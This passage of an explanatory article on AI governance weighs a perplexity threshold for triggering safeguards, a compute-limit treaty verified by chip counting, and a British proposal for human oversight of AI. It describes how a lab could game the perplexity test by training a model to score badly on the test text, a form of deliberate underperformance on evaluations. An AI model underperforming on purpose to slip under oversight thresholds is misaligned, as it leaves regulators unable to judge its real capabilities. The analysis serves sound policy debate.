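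A limit could therefore be a minimum perplexity on an agreed collection of text, and a model that scored below it would trigger the demand for safeguards. An evaluator could verify the score by running the model on text the lab had never seen. Labs would have to adjust for how each model divides text into tokens, since a perplexity of 16 on four-character tokens is equivalent to a perplexity of 2 per character. Calculating perplexity is quick and requires little judgment, unlike assessing whether an agent has done good research.

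Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own perplexity figures and an offer to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. It mostly reflects pretraining, while reinforcement learning teaches a model to carry out long tasks. Two models could have the same perplexity even though only one could run a research project. Kaplan also expects a perplexity limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, because the limit wouldn't count the resulting gains.

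His other objection is that the measure is easy to game. A lab trying to stay within the limit wants its model to predict the test text badly, and a bad score is much easier to produce than a good one. The lab could leave similar text out of the training data, or train the model to be less confident on such text while keeping its other abilities. Evaluators could make this harder by choosing the text in secret and inspecting how the lab trained the model, but they would then need far more access than the test alone requires.

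Kaplan works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, but these objections don't depend on trusting him. Perplexity is still useful as an early warning, alongside tests of what a model can do after all its training, but it would be too easy to get around if it were the only limit.

### Agreements between governments

A promise between American labs wouldn't bind Chinese ones, so some proposals involve governments. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written one of the most detailed proposals. In their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. The ban would cover models well below today's frontier. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the limit.

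Governments would verify this by counting chips. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the training limit.

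Better algorithms could undermine these thresholds. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. Kaplan says the recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress, which makes this a serious weakness. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well, but an idea would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a warehouse of chips. They also accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

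The British proposal is less demanding. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

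Burnham warned that AI could soon begin to improve itself without human direction. The proposal has no clearer trigger than this, and nobody has said how to recognise that point or what labs would then have to do. The independent checks could verify compliance, but only if governments agree on who carries them out and what they may see. In the United States and China, where most frontier labs work, outsiders would have to be allowed to examine some of each country's most valuable secrets. If the negotiators avoid the subject to get more signatures, each government will decide for itself whether its own labs comply.
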